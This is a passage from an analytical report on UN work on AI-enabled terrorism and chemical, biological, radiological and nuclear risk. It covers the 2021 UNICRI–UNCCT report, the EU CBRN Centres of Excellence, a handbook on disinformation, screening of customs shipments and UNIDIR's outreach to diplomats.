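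They concluded that AI-enhanced malicious software was "still in its infancy" and that most such attacks were theoretical. Martin Roesler of Trend Micro sounded more alarmed in the press release, saying that criminals were already using AI to guess passwords, clone voices and get past the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and that many more "malicious innovations" were on the way (UNICRI, 2020). The two statements are compatible, since cloning a voice requires no malicious software. But Trend Micro makes money from customers who fear such attacks, so readers have some reason to prefer the more cautious statement.

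The choice of partner shows that UNICRI works with the security industry. A security company sees attacks on its customers and follows the forums where criminals trade tools, so it can tell the police a good deal about criminal activity, but it has no control over the information that someone else's chatbot gives about a toxin. Of the study's five recommendations, only the call for secure ways of designing AI is aimed mainly at AI developers. The others concern using AI to fight crime, defensive research, less politically loaded rhetoric, and partnerships between government and business.

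### How UNICRI and UNCCT produced the 2021 report

UNICRI's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics wrote the terrorism report with UNCCT's unit for cybersecurity and new technologies, and Saudi Arabia paid for it. The two teams started from the study with Trend Micro and worked mostly from published material, such as articles, official reports and news stories.

On 9 February 2021, UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre held an online meeting of experts to review and validate the report. Participants came from bodies including Europol, NATO, the Russian foreign ministry, Chatham House and several British universities. Three cybersecurity companies, Link11, Malwarebytes and Trend Micro, also took part. Trend Micro had helped write the study on which the report built. The list of participants includes no developer of general-purpose AI models, so nobody at the meeting could say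 from experience how well a developer could detect or refuse a dangerous request.

The organisers asked 27 participants how likely the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was. Twelve (44%) called it "very likely" and the other 15 (56%) called it "somewhat likely".

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the published result gives no time limit and does not specify how serious the use would have to be. UNICRI and UNCCT define malicious use mainly by the user's intent, so a recruiter who used software to translate a propaganda leaflet would arguably count. An expert could therefore consider malicious use very likely but still think an AI-assisted attack improbable. The organisers had also chosen the participants, who had come to discuss a report on terrorist use of AI.

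### Why AI might appeal to terrorists

The participants gave four main reasons for concern. The first was that AI is becoming easier to obtain and use, since many popular algorithms are free to download. People who can't use them may be able to pay a criminal to do it. In November 2020 a digital rights activist reportedly paid 16,000 roubles, about $200, for access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a detailed report of her own movements.

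The second reason was scale, because a program can repeat an attack many times with little extra effort. UNICRI and UNCCT cite an experiment in which software and a person each sent deceptive messages on Twitter. The software reached 819 users and succeeded with 275, while the person reached 129 and succeeded with 49. At the rates they give, both worked for about two hours. The person's success rate was slightly higher, at 38% against 34%, but the software found more than five times as many victims.

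Third, the participants thought terrorists have an advantage over the authorities. Even a failed attack can frighten people, whereas the police have to stop every attack. The police must also consider privacy and other rights before they use AI, which terrorists are unlikely to do. The fourth reason was society's growing dependence on data and connected machines, including in hospitals, power supply, and biological and nuclear facilities.

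These are good reasons to expect more digital crime, but weaker reasons to expect chemical or biological attacks. Software can send another thousand messages with almost no extra effort, whereas an attacker still has to make each batch of an agent.

### The 16 possible uses

UNICRI and UNCCT sort the uses by purpose and warn that some fit under more than one heading. They say the list does not indicate how likely any use is. The last column of the table gives examples of the evidence they had in 2021.

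| Purpose | Possible uses | Examples of the evidence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Overloading websites, malicious software, ransomware, password guessing, defeating website puzzles, encryption and decryption | Islamic State had overloaded websites with simple tools; researchers had demonstrated AI versions of several attacks |
| Physical attacks | Self-driving vehicles, drones with facial recognition, genetically targeted biological weapons | Islamic State had used drones under human control and tried out a remote-controlled car |
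| Raising money | Fake voices, automated trading in cryptocurrency | Criminals had used a cloned voice to ask a company for $244,000 |
| Propaganda | Fake videos and other manipulated content | Most fake videos were pornographic |
| Other tactics | Surveillance, fake online identities, passports that match two faces, online deception | A suspected spy had used a computer-generated face on LinkedIn |

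Most of this evidence concerns criminals, spies and researchers. UNICRI and UNCCT argue that cybercriminals adopt technology early, so their behaviour can indicate what terrorists may do later. That argument is reasonable for fraud, because both groups want money. It is weaker for physical attacks, because few criminals have a reason to put a bomb in a driverless car.

The direct evidence about terrorists was thin. A 2016 video showed Islamic State testing a car with mannequins inside to fool observers, but someone was steering it by remote control. In 2020 a supporter of the group circulated a video about facial recognition, which it presented mostly as something the authorities might use to catch people. UN monitors of Islamic State and al-Qaida concluded that neither made significant progress with technology in late 2020.

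Drones were the best precedent for terrorist use of AI. Islamic State used them successfully less than a year after its first known interest in them, and one of its early drone attacks in Iraq killed two Kurdish fighters. But the group could buy drones in a shop and needed only to attach explosives and learn to fly them. For most of the 16 uses, nothing on sale was as close to a finished weapon.

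### What the report says about biological weapons

The passage on biological weapons, about a page long, begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, which Guterres had said exposed the world's vulnerability to bioterrorism, among other threats. UNICRI and UNCCT then describe how AI might help someone make a disease that affects only certain people. Researchers share genetic data through databases, and someone with access could use it to train a model. If certain genetic markers reliably distinguished one ethnic group from another, the model might help design a pathogen that attacked only people with those markers.

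They add that biotechnology researchers do not yet know how to target particular groups in this way, and that an attempt would require advanced skills and specialised equipment. They offer no case, experiment or estimate of how much AI would help. Their sources include remarks by Guterres, a magazine article, an academic paper on turning genetic data into a weapon, and a genetics study of differences between ethnic groups.

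That last study is about telling groups apart, which is much easier than harming only one of them. A computer can guess a person's ancestry by combining many small genetic differences, but most common variants occur in every population and are just more frequent in some. A pathogen that depended on one such variant would probably miss many of the intended victims and infect many other people. Terrorists who want to cause mass casualties would have little need for such precision.

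UNICRI and UNCCT chose an exotic weapon, and so did not address the more ordinary question of whether AI could help a group produce a known agent. They discuss chatbots as tools for propaganda and deception, but none of the 16 uses they list is technical advice from a language model, now the most familiar worry about AI and these weapons. That omission is understandable, since they wrote more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The list also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

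The report's discussion of drones mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, because it had bought two remote-controlled aircraft with spray attachments. The cult also tried to make biological weapons but failed to cause mass casualties with them. Officials would have learned more about the risk from a step-by-step account of what went wrong, with an assessment of which problems software could have solved, than from a page on genetic targeting.

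### Three scenarios and what the experts made of them

UNICRI and UNCCT also wrote three fictional scenarios to help officials imagine an attack, and asked the experts to rate how likely each one was, from 0 to 5.

- Hackers spoil a country's vaccine supply and bring down the prime minister with a fake recording. Average rating: 3.1.
- Five drones with facial recognition find and kill a critic of a terrorist group. Average rating: 2.8.
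- Terrorists use passports that match more than one face to cross borders before and after a bombing. Average rating: 3.8.

The passport scenario is the simplest, so a high rating for it makes sense. The rating for the vaccine scenario is harder to accept. The hackers have to identify a hospital manager from camera images, guess her password, decrypt the vaccine files, warm the freezers without setting off an alarm, erase their traces, and make a recording that ends a political career. If each of these six steps had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had worked, a group that attempted the whole plan would succeed about 12% of the time.

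The experts may have been rating the chance of a broader event, such as any serious cyberattack on a vaccine programme. A detailed story can also seem more probable than a bare statement because it is easier to picture, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Scenarios are useful for exercises, where officials can find out whom they would have to call, but they are much less suitable for measuring a threat.

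UNICRI and UNCCT are more careful in their own assessment of the threat, which they treat as a combination of intention and capability. For intention, they use a list of qualities that the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin thinks attract armed groups to a new weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to move and hide, and effective. AI was often not effective, and they cite an estimate that 87% of data science projects are never put to use. But such groups also like technology that works in many settings and makes other tools more powerful, and AI fits that description better.

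UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre report that Islamic State's hackers mostly ran programs that other people had written. They conclude that terrorists' technical ability to use AI "may be considered low" and that the threat might not be imminent, but advise governments to err on the side of caution. They think terrorists may find it easier to fool other people's AI. For example, an artist made Google Maps show a traffic jam by walking through Berlin with 99 mobile phones. A terrorist with no expertise in AI could use the same trick to delay ambulances or send a crowd towards an attack.

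### The recommendations

The recommendations are for counter-terrorism agencies, police, policymakers, industry and academia, and come from the experts' comments at the February meeting. Most are general, such as following how terrorists adopt AI, studying the law, raising awareness, training people, cooperating, and considering guidelines for responding to AI-enabled attacks. UNICRI and UNCCT also suggest exploring rules and certification to protect AI systems against hostile use and to make someone accountable for misuse. They set no deadlines and do not rank the recommendations.

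Two of the recommendations are relevant to biological risk. One is to study how AI is converging with other technologies, including biotechnology. The other is to make researchers, especially students and grant applicants, aware of possible misuse from the earliest stages of development. UNODA and SIPRI began doing much the same in student workshops two years later, although their project originated separately.

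Another recommendation is to promote caution without "over-hyping" the threat. This is good advice, but the report makes it hard to follow because the survey and the drone swarm are more alarming than the assessment of what terrorists could actually do.

### Police use of AI in South and South-East Asia

UNICRI and UNCCT also studied the use of AI against terrorism in *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Japan funded. The report introduces the subject to police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia. Recruiters in these regions rely heavily on social media, and more than 1,500 people are believed to have travelled from there to territory held by Islamic State. Of 21 Singaporeans held for terrorism-related activities between 2015 and 2018, 19 had been radicalised by the group's online propaganda.

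UNICRI and UNCCT describe six ways an agency might use AI:

- predicting terrorist activity
- spotting signs that someone is becoming radicalised
- detecting false information that terrorists spread
- finding and removing terrorist content
- answering extremist messages
- sorting large amounts of data

Much of the study covers what can go wrong. Most language software works best in English and a few other major languages, but people in Asia speak roughly 2,300 languages. Software also handles sarcasm and slang poorly. A far-right group in the United States openly shared bomb-making guidance on Facebook because the company's algorithms did not recognise the group's code words.

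False alarms are a serious problem for the first two uses, because very few people are terrorists. In a country with 10 million social media users, 100 of whom are planning violence, a program that finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would still flag about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be planning violence. The police could not investigate them all, and a government might be tempted to use the list against its critics.

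Police searching for people interested in chemical or biological weapons would have the same difficulty, since most people who ask about dangerous substances have an innocent reason.

UNICRI and UNCCT therefore want a trained person to review every result and make the final decision. They also want agencies to assess the effect on human rights before using a system, and governments to pass laws that prevent its use against journalists and legitimate protest. They recommend that agencies build their own technical knowledge so that they control the systems they use, and that they work with social media companies to get access to data from the region. These recommendations are more specific than those in the terrorism report, probably because police forces elsewhere were already using similar tools and had made mistakes that others could learn from.

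### How a 2021 report became news in 2025

On 27 June 2025, Koithara described the 2021 terrorism report as a "new UN report" from May 2025 in *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, an article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The title, the survey of 27 experts and the four reasons for concern given in the article all match the 2021 report.

UNICRI and UNCCT's *Algorithms and Terrorism* certainly dates from 2021. It carries a 2021 copyright notice, the expert meeting took place that February, and the companion study on Asia cites it as a 2021 work. It is less clear where the May 2025 date came from. UNICRI's web page for the report shows no publication date, so a journalist who found it there could easily have assumed it was recent.

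The mistake matters because the report's finding was out of date. UNICRI and UNCCT finished the report when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the language model that worried people. Their statement that they had found no clear evidence of direct terrorist use of AI described the situation in early 2021. Koithara repeated it alongside an alarming forecast as though it were still true in mid-2025, but supporters of Islamic State had published AI-made propaganda by then.

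Koithara's article also left out some of the report's caution. The headline uses the answer "very likely", which fewer than half of the experts had chosen. Koithara described the remote-controlled car as a test of self-driving cars. He also wrote that the UN bodies wanted tighter regulation of open-source AI platforms, but they recommended only exploring rules and certification for AI systems in general.

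The newspaper story shows that people can keep repeating a striking survey result after circumstances have changed, though a single story can't show how UN research usually spreads. UNICRI could easily reduce the problem by putting a date on the page and adding a short note on which forecasts have come true.

### What has happened since 2021

The forecast has been most accurate about propaganda. In 2024, after the attack on a concert hall near Moscow, supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins with computer-generated presenters. UNICRI and UNCCT had expected fake videos of politicians and personalised recruitment messages, so the details differ, but they were right that extremists would use AI to produce media more cheaply.

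The report was also right about fraud, though the known cases mostly involve criminals. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were faked. The cyber extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 went further than most of the report's examples, because the criminals let the model make important decisions. Terrorists could copy both methods, but these cases are not evidence that they have.

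There is much less sign of the more spectacular physical attacks. Driverless car bombs and drones that use facial recognition to find a target have not become common terrorist weapons, and a disease that targets one ethnic group remains speculative. Terrorists can do a great deal of harm with guns, knives and ordinary vehicles, which are cheaper and more reliable.

Two American cases from 2025 point to a use missing from the list, asking a chatbot for technical advice. In January, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In June, federal prosecutors alleged that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The FBI called the second attack terrorism but described the first as a suicide. Both men used conventional explosives, not chemical, biological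 or radiological weapons.

Police and court records of this kind are better evidence than a survey, but a chat log can show only what a suspect asked and what the program answered, not whether he would have failed without it. To establish that, investigators would have to find out what else he had read and whether the answers solved a problem he could not have solved with a search engine. The German ricin case that Blum describes is a useful comparison because that man got his instructions from human contacts, without a chatbot.

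The records also leave out people who were never caught and those who gave up when a model refused to help. AI companies hold some of that information. If they told UNICRI how many users they had reported to the police for apparently serious attempts to make a chemical or biological weapon, UNICRI could publish the total without revealing names or methods. The total would be imperfect because companies may count differently, but it would be a start. UNICRI would need to work with AI developers as closely as it has worked with Trend Micro.

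UNICRI's later work has continued to focus on policing. In 2023 it published a toolkit with Interpol to help police forces use AI responsibly, which addresses many of the concerns in the Asian study. Another joint study with UNCCT, in 2024, examined how terrorists might buy cyberattacks from criminals on the dark web, following up the 2021 idea that terrorists can pay for skills they lack. UNICRI works on chemical, biological and nuclear materials mainly through a separate programme for the officials who would respond to an incident.

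### Whether such studies do more harm than good

A critic could say that studies like the 2021 report inflate fear because they describe what could happen without showing how often it does. UNICRI and UNCCT acknowledge part of this criticism. They cite Renske van der Veer, a Dutch terrorism researcher, who warns that consultants and companies may exaggerate a danger for which they sell the remedy, and that non-experts find it hard to tell exaggerated dangers from real ones.

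Exaggerated fear is harmful. A police force that prepares for drone swarms has less money for the attacks it is more likely to face. A frightened government may also buy the kind of surveillance software whose dangers the companion study describes, and use it on innocent people.

UNICRI and UNCCT reply by citing the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American commission that investigated them partly blamed a failure of imagination, and encouraged the government to make imagination a routine part of assessing threats. If officials wait for the first case before they prepare, they will be too late to protect its victims. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

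If there were a 10% chance each year that terrorists would carry out a serious attack with a biological weapon that AI helped them make, there would still be a 59% chance of five years passing without one. If the annual risk were 1%, that chance would be 95%. Because five years without such an attack are likely in either case, a government can't tell from them which of these two very different risks it faces.

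The same arithmetic does not support any particular forecast, so officials need evidence other than past attacks, such as tests of what models can explain, experiments on how much beginners can do with a model's help, and records of failed attempts. UNICRI and UNCCT offered none of this for biological weapons. The need to look ahead justified a study, but it was also a reason to spend more than a page on the worst outcome.

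Another remedy would be to make forecasts that can be proved wrong. The 27 experts could have estimated, for example, the chance that by the end of 2025 a court would convict someone who had used a cloned voice to raise money for terrorists, or who had used AI to help make a toxin for an attack. UNICRI could then have compared the estimates with what happened. A common method scores each forecast by squaring the difference between it and the result, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not occur, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 30% forecast scores 0.09.

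A few such questions would show which experts tend to exaggerate risk and which underestimate it, so officials could give more weight to those with a good record. The questions would not prove who is right about rare catastrophes. In 2025, it would also have been much harder to mistake the report for a new one if half of its forecasts had been about to expire.

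## UNICRI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and the place of AI in it

Most of UNICRI's work on CBRN materials prepares officials for chemical leaks, smuggled radioactive sources and deliberate attacks, and has little to do with AI. In this work, UNICRI discusses AI mainly as a way to spread or detect false information about an emergency. It gives little attention to the possibility that a chatbot might advise an attacker.

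### How the Centres of Excellence work

Much of this work takes place through the EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence, which began in 2010. The Centres are a network of officials, not laboratories. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence*, the network has 63 partner countries in eight regions and is the EU's largest civilian security programme abroad. The European Commission leads and funds it, and UNICRI helps the countries cooperate.

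Countries join voluntarily and decide for themselves what they need. As Trapp (2017), in *The EU's CBRN Centres of Excellence Initiative after Six Years*, explains, the EU wanted to get away from fragmented projects in which a donor gave and a country received, because these did little to win lasting commitment from the country. The EU Global Threats programme's *The EU CBRN CoE Network* and Trapp describe much the same steps for every partner:

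1. The government appoints a national focal point, an official who brings together a team from ministries, police, customs, laboratories and other bodies.
2. The team assesses the country's risks and needs, using a questionnaire and help from the EU's Joint Research Centre.
3. The team writes a national action plan that sets priorities and targets and gives someone responsibility for each.
4. Focal points from the same region compare their needs and propose joint projects.
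5. The Commission reviews the proposals and pays contractors to carry out those it approves.

Each region has a small support secretariat in one of the partner countries. The host government nominates the secretariat's head, UNICRI supplies a coordinator, and the EU adds a technical expert.

A ministry that dislikes answering a European official's questions about its dangerous materials may accept a UN coordinator, and Trapp credits UNICRI's UN status with helping it gain access when the network was new. UNICRI managed the first 19 projects and was responsible for evaluating their results, so those early evaluations are not independent. It has since concentrated on running the network.

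Malawi shows how slowly a country can move through the steps. It was a partner by early 2017, when Trapp listed it among ten countries served by the secretariat in Nairobi. In May 2025, UNICRI reported a national workshop in Malawi to raise awareness of the risks of CBRN materials. A country may have to hold such workshops more than once, because focal points need them to persuade other ministries to take part and officials change jobs, but Malawi had by then been a partner for at least eight years.

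A hypothetical case in Malawi, which has a uranium mine at Kayelekera in the north, illustrates the later steps. The national team finds that border officers have no agreed procedure for a damaged truck carrying uranium concentrate, so it adds the problem to the action plan and makes the customs service responsible for solving it. Zambia, a member of the same regional group, finds a similar gap on its side of the border. The Nairobi secretariat brings the two countries' focal points together, they draft a joint proposal, and the Commission funds a project in which local and European experts train both countries' officers. A field exercise at the border then tests whether the officers can work together.

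That example is invented, but other countries have reached these stages. UNICRI reported in 2025 that Burkina Faso had presented its action plan and that North Macedonia was already revising its own. Tanzania has held an exercise on responding to a CBRN incident.

Trapp reports that the European Court of Auditors praised the initiative in 2014 for covering accidents and natural events as well as crime, for starting from countries' own needs, and for getting neighbours in regions such as the Middle East to discuss security. He also describes the difficulty of giving focal points enough authority to summon people from other ministries, and enough staff and money to do what the network asked of them. Trapp knows the initiative well but is not a detached observer, since he has advised the Commission and served on four teams that evaluated the initiative.

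More recent evidence comes from the EU itself. Its project to place technical experts in the regional secretariats runs from 2023 to the start of 2029 and costs €14.9 million, or about €40,000 per country per year. The EU Global Threats programme credits the project with supporting up to 35 workshops on needs assessments and action plans and about 45 meetings of national teams. A new Iraqi law that gives all the country's CBRN work a legal basis is a firmer result than these counts of meetings, although it doesn't show whether responders there would now handle an attack better.

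### Where AI enters

UNICRI had connected AI with this network by October 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release, when it listed an event on national CBRN action plans and "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence". Events on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed that November and a year later.

AI has nevertheless not become a regular part of the process. The EU does not mention it in its general descriptions of how countries assess their needs and write their plans. A national team could include AI among its risks, since each country sets its own priorities and the network has already expanded to cover cybersecurity and climate change. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many teams have done so, because a completed questionnaire lists a country's weak points and few governments would want to publish it.

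UNICRI follows new technology through a centre in Geneva called Security Improvements through Research, Technology and Innovation (SIRIO). According to UNICRI's *Technology and CBRN*, the centre works with companies, research institutions and governments on supply chains, critical infrastructure and cyberspace, and on possible risks from AI, biotechnology and other fields. In UNICRI's view, new technology can help officials manage dangerous materials and detect crimes, but a plant that depends on computers also gives intruders more ways in.

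Several of the events UNICRI lists under this heading concern food fraud, counterfeit goods and the trade in precious metals. One of SIRIO's partners is SICPA, a Swiss company that makes security inks and systems for tracing products. Like Trend Micro, another of UNICRI's corporate partners, SICPA sells security products.

UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre dealt more directly with weapons in a report on technology and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, which Saudi Arabia also funded. UNICRI's *Science, Technology and Innovation* (2021), an account of the launch, says the report was meant to analyse how scientific advances could help terrorists acquire or use such weapons and to identify technology that could counter them. The account does not mention AI. The head of Iraq's non-proliferation authority said at the launch that toxic chemicals had caused more than 2,500 casualties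 in a single attack during the fighting against Islamic State. The exact number may be different, but the group used chemicals without help from a language model.

UNICRI's training for police and prosecutors covers the period just before and after a CBRN crime. In July 2026, UNICRI reported a tabletop exercise on investigating and prosecuting CBRN crimes in Ukraine, and its third practical training on special operations against radiological and nuclear trafficking. It has also published a prosecutor's guide to chemical and biological crimes, held a mock trial for Ukrainian officials, and worked with the OPCW on chemical security laws and their enforcement in Africa. None of these activities has AI in its title.

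| Activity | How UNICRI or the EU presents AI |
|---|---|
| Centres of Excellence | Not in the general description of the steps |
| SIRIO and the technology programme | Threat and tool |
| 2021 report on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism | Not in the account of the launch, which refers to technology in general |
| Handbook on CBRN disinformation | Threat and tool |
| Training on trafficking, investigation and prosecution | Not in the titles |
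| Chemical security laws, with the OPCW | Not in the title |

The entries for training and chemical security are the least certain, because a course can cover AI without mentioning it in its public description. Prosecutors now have a practical reason to study AI, since a record of a suspect asking a chatbot about a toxin may help to prove intent. A defence lawyer can answer that a student or pest controller might have asked the same thing. Prosecutors would have to get the record from a company that is probably in another country, show that nobody has altered it, and connect it with something the suspect bought or made. Most of this is ordinary investigative work, so UNICRI could add it to an existing mock trial at little cost.

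### The handbook on disinformation

UNICRI's clearest published treatment of AI in the CBRN field is the *Handbook to combat CBRN disinformation* (Marelli and Diaz Garcia, 2022), which the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) funded. The handbook is for people in health services, ministries, laboratories and similar bodies who may become targets of false stories. Marelli and Diaz Garcia define disinformation as false information spread deliberately to cause harm, and list three possible aims: destroying trust in institutions, stirring up fear and violence, and making money.

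Marelli and Diaz Garcia first present AI as a threat, because software can imitate a person's face, voice and way of speaking and so produce convincing false news reports. But their example of a deepfake is a video of Barack Obama that Californian researchers made to study deepfake detection, and the real cases they present alongside it needed no AI. In March 2022, for instance, somebody put a false caption about a fire at the Fukushima nuclear plant on two genuine photographs, one of a refinery fire in 2011 and the other of firefighters after an attack on a Tokyo train.

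An annex presents AI as a tool and lists programs that estimate whether a social media account is automated, check factual claims, or help the World Health Organization see which health topics people are discussing. The list gives no error rates, which a ministry would need before relying on any of these programs. UNICRI discussed the advantages and limits of such tools at one of its later courses.

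The main advice is about what people should do and doesn't require software. An organisation should first analyse the false claim and decide whether to answer, because a reply can give an obscure rumour a larger audience. If it does answer, it should state the facts, warn that a false claim is coming, explain why the claim is wrong, and then repeat the facts.

UNICRI finished the handbook in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. One technique it describes, imitating scientific debate, has since become much easier. It used to take some knowledge to write a plausible paper claiming that a laboratory had leaked a virus, but a language model can now draft one in minutes. In a later article, *CBRN disinformation as strategic weapon*, Lentzos and Bowsher warn that AI is making persuasive scientific forgeries easier to produce. They also describe a tracker, launched in 2025 under a G7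 initiative, that records cases of CBRN disinformation and measures how far they spread. UNICRI has continued to teach the subject, with a Ukrainian edition of the handbook in 2023, an exercise in Kyiv in 2024 and, according to UNICRI, a course in Bern in May 2025.

Software that detects false claims may be least useful for the most serious ones, because officials may have to act even when they believe a claim is false. In May 2005, New Zealand's government received a letter claiming that someone had released foot-and-mouth disease on Waiheke Island. Officials thought it was a hoax, but they still quarantined the island and watched its animals for 14 days.

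If a missed outbreak would have cost 1,000 times as much as these precautions (an invented figure), the precautions would have been worthwhile as long as the chance that the letter was genuine was greater than 1 in 1,000. Even if a program had estimated a 99% probability of a hoax, there would still have been a 1 in 100 chance that the letter was genuine, so the government should have acted anyway.

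### Finding a suspicious shipment

Machine learning looks more promising for customs officers, who must choose which of many shipments to examine. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a report on a meeting of the G7-led Global Partnership against weapons of mass destruction, describes two related projects. MATCH uses a shared digital ledger to simplify declarations of international transfers of dual-use chemicals, and Interpol's BioTracker uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats. Neither is a UNICRI project, but UNICRI trains the kind of officials who would have to act on such warnings.

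A program that screens chemical shipments could use customs declarations, which give the sender, buyer, substance, quantity, price and route. Engineers could train it on normal shipments, as the VERIBIO researchers do with bacteria, because very few known cases of chemicals diverted to weapons would be available and it would be hard to train the program to recognise one. The program would score each new shipment by how unusual it is for that kind of buyer, and an officer would examine any that scored above a chosen limit. For example, a paint factory that suddenly ordered ten times its normal quantity through an unknown middleman would get a high score.

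In an example with invented numbers, a country handles 200,000 chemical shipments a year, and 20 of them are attempts to divert chemicals to a weapon. With a low limit, the program flags 90% of the diversions and 1% of the innocent shipments, which gives 18 real cases and about 2,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flags are wrong because real cases are so rare, which is the same problem as in the search for terrorists on social media.

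The program is still useful, because officers who examined about 2,000 shipments at random would probably find no diversion at all. The table shows this and two ways of reducing false alarms. One is to raise the limit, so that the program flags only 60% of diversions but also only 0.1% of innocent shipments. The other is to keep the low limit and have an officer check each flagged buyer's licence and call its factory. In this example, that check clears 95% of innocent buyers and mistakenly clears 10% of guilty ones.

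| Method | Diversions found | Innocent shipments still under suspicion | Share of suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 random inspections | 0.2 on average | None, if inspections are reliable | Not applicable |
| Program, low limit | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Program, high limit | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| Program, low limit, then a check on the buyer | 16 | 100 | 14% |

The second check gives the best result here because it takes little time and uses different information. If each check takes two hours, 2,018 of them would occupy two or three full-time officers. A government could afford that, and an innocent company would face only a short delay. Seizing every flagged shipment instead would disrupt about 2,000 lawful deliveries to stop 18 diversions.

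For even half of its flags to be correct without a second check, the program could wrongly flag at most about one innocent shipment in 11,000. Such a low rate would be hard to prove, because the country sees only 20 real cases a year and probably does not learn of them all. The program could also miss the front companies that worry Blum. If a front company took over a real business and kept placing the same orders, the program would find nothing unusual, and the company's licence would satisfy the officer too.

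### What governments and companies are asked to do

Marelli and Diaz Garcia want governments, schools, the media and technology companies to act together against disinformation. Their proposals include monitoring social media, investing in tools that identify false news, teaching people to judge sources, passing laws that respect human rights, and training police and prosecutors. They include technology companies because false stories spread on their platforms, and do not address how a developer should test a model for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge.

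Chemical suppliers get more attention, though usually through a regulator. In the Gulf region, according to the EU, the Centres of Excellence helped improve licensing procedures and update lists of hazardous chemicals. Along Africa's Atlantic coast, countries improved their handling of dangerous goods in transport and at high-risk sites. Such rules can stop an attacker who has learned how to make a weapon but still needs the chemicals.

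UNICRI and the FBI developed the International Network on Biotechnology, which promotes education about responsible life science among universities, research institutes and other organisations. This education could reach scientists who provide biological services, but it does not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

Companies may get a larger role in the Centres of Excellence. National teams can already include private industry, and in April 2026 UNICRI published a call for expressions of interest from the private sector. AI developers would be new to the network, which is made up mostly of officials. The United States and China, where the most capable models come from, are not partner countries. Abu Dhabi is one possible place to start involving AI developers, since Trapp places the secretariat for the Gulf countries there and a government research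 institute in the city has trained the Falcon family of language models.

The Wilton Park report is more direct about AI. It shares SIPRI's concern that small AI companies may be less aware of the dangers than the leading ones. It proposes that the Global Partnership's 31 members support risk assessments with technology companies, and evaluate, train and monitor AI models to make their use in the CBRN field safe. It warns that open "hackathons", in which volunteers look for weaknesses, are a poor way to test for CBRN dangers because the volunteers might create new risks. The proposals reflect the rapporteur's understanding of one meeting and do not bind the Partnership.

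### How well this fits the worry about general-purpose models

A fire crew trained to recognise a nerve agent and decontaminate the victims will save just as many people whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a chemistry degree. UNICRI can therefore train responders without first settling the argument between AI researchers and biosecurity specialists. The training also prepares crews for a leaking chlorine tank, which is far more likely than an attack.

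However, preparation cannot fully replace prevention. If AI doubled the number of chemical attacks and better training cut the deaths in each by 30%, total deaths would still rise by 40%. Preparation is even less of a substitute against a contagious disease, which may have reached several countries before a doctor in the first one recognises it. The most valuable measures then come earlier, when a model refuses to help or a supplier rejects an order, and UNICRI's courses for police and emergency services have little effect on either.

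UNICRI could connect its work on AI with its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk without becoming an AI testing institute. It already helps national teams assess their needs, and it could add questions to the assessment questionnaire about whether the police know how to obtain a suspect's chat records from a company abroad, and whether local suppliers of toxic chemicals or synthetic DNA check their customers. Many of the 63 countries would probably answer no. Focal points could then propose a joint project to address these gaps, as they would for any other.

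## How the research reaches diplomats and governments

UNICRI trains many of the officials who would respond to an attack, so it reaches its audience directly. UNIDIR's research on AI depends on diplomats to use it, and they may ignore it or never see it. UNIDIR counts its readers and participants but has little evidence of what they did afterwards. In 2025 several of its proposals on military AI resembled recommendations the Secretary-General later made, though most of those recommendations could have come from other sources.

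### From a study to a government's position

A briefing note is more useful than a long study to a diplomat who has a week to draft a statement on AI, because it explains the issue in a few pages and suggests what a government might want to address. UNIDIR also runs a yearly orientation course with UNODA for diplomats in Geneva, and holds side events (informal meetings alongside an official session).

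UNIDIR can also put its ideas on the official record by replying when the Secretary-General asks for views, or by writing a paper with governments. In 2025, for example, UNIDIR and 24 states submitted a paper on women, peace and security to a committee preparing the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Advice to the chair of a negotiation may have more effect, since the chair often drafts the text that everyone else amends. UNIDIR was technical adviser to a group of experts on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms imports and exports. UNIDIR says its research on small armed uncrewed vessels led to a proposal to change what the register covers. This is one of the clearest links between a study and a negotiation in UNIDIR's annual report, although the result was a proposal, not a decision. UNIDIR reports nothing comparable on AI and weapons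 of mass destruction.

Every quarter UNIDIR briefs the UN's regional groups, through which states coordinate their positions. The 2025 briefings cost only $17,023 and covered the Non-Proliferation Treaty review, home-made weapons, cyberviolence and sexual violence in war, so none was mainly about AI. UNIDIR had invited representatives of all the regional groups to a separate online series on military AI from 16 to 18 December 2024, according to its *Security and technology briefings* (2024).

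### What the figures for 2025 measure

UNIDIR's figures describe how much it produced and how many people it reached. They do not show whether any government changed its position.

| UNIDIR's figure for 2025 | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 132 publications | Output, including 21 translations | Whether officials read them |
| 175 events | Activity | Whether the people who attended had a decision to make |
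| About 21,000 participants | Attendance in person and online | How many worked for governments, and how many came more than once |
| Downloads in 193 countries | Geographical spread | Who downloaded what, and why |
| 47 diplomats from 44 states and delegations in the orientation course | People trained | What they later wrote or negotiated |
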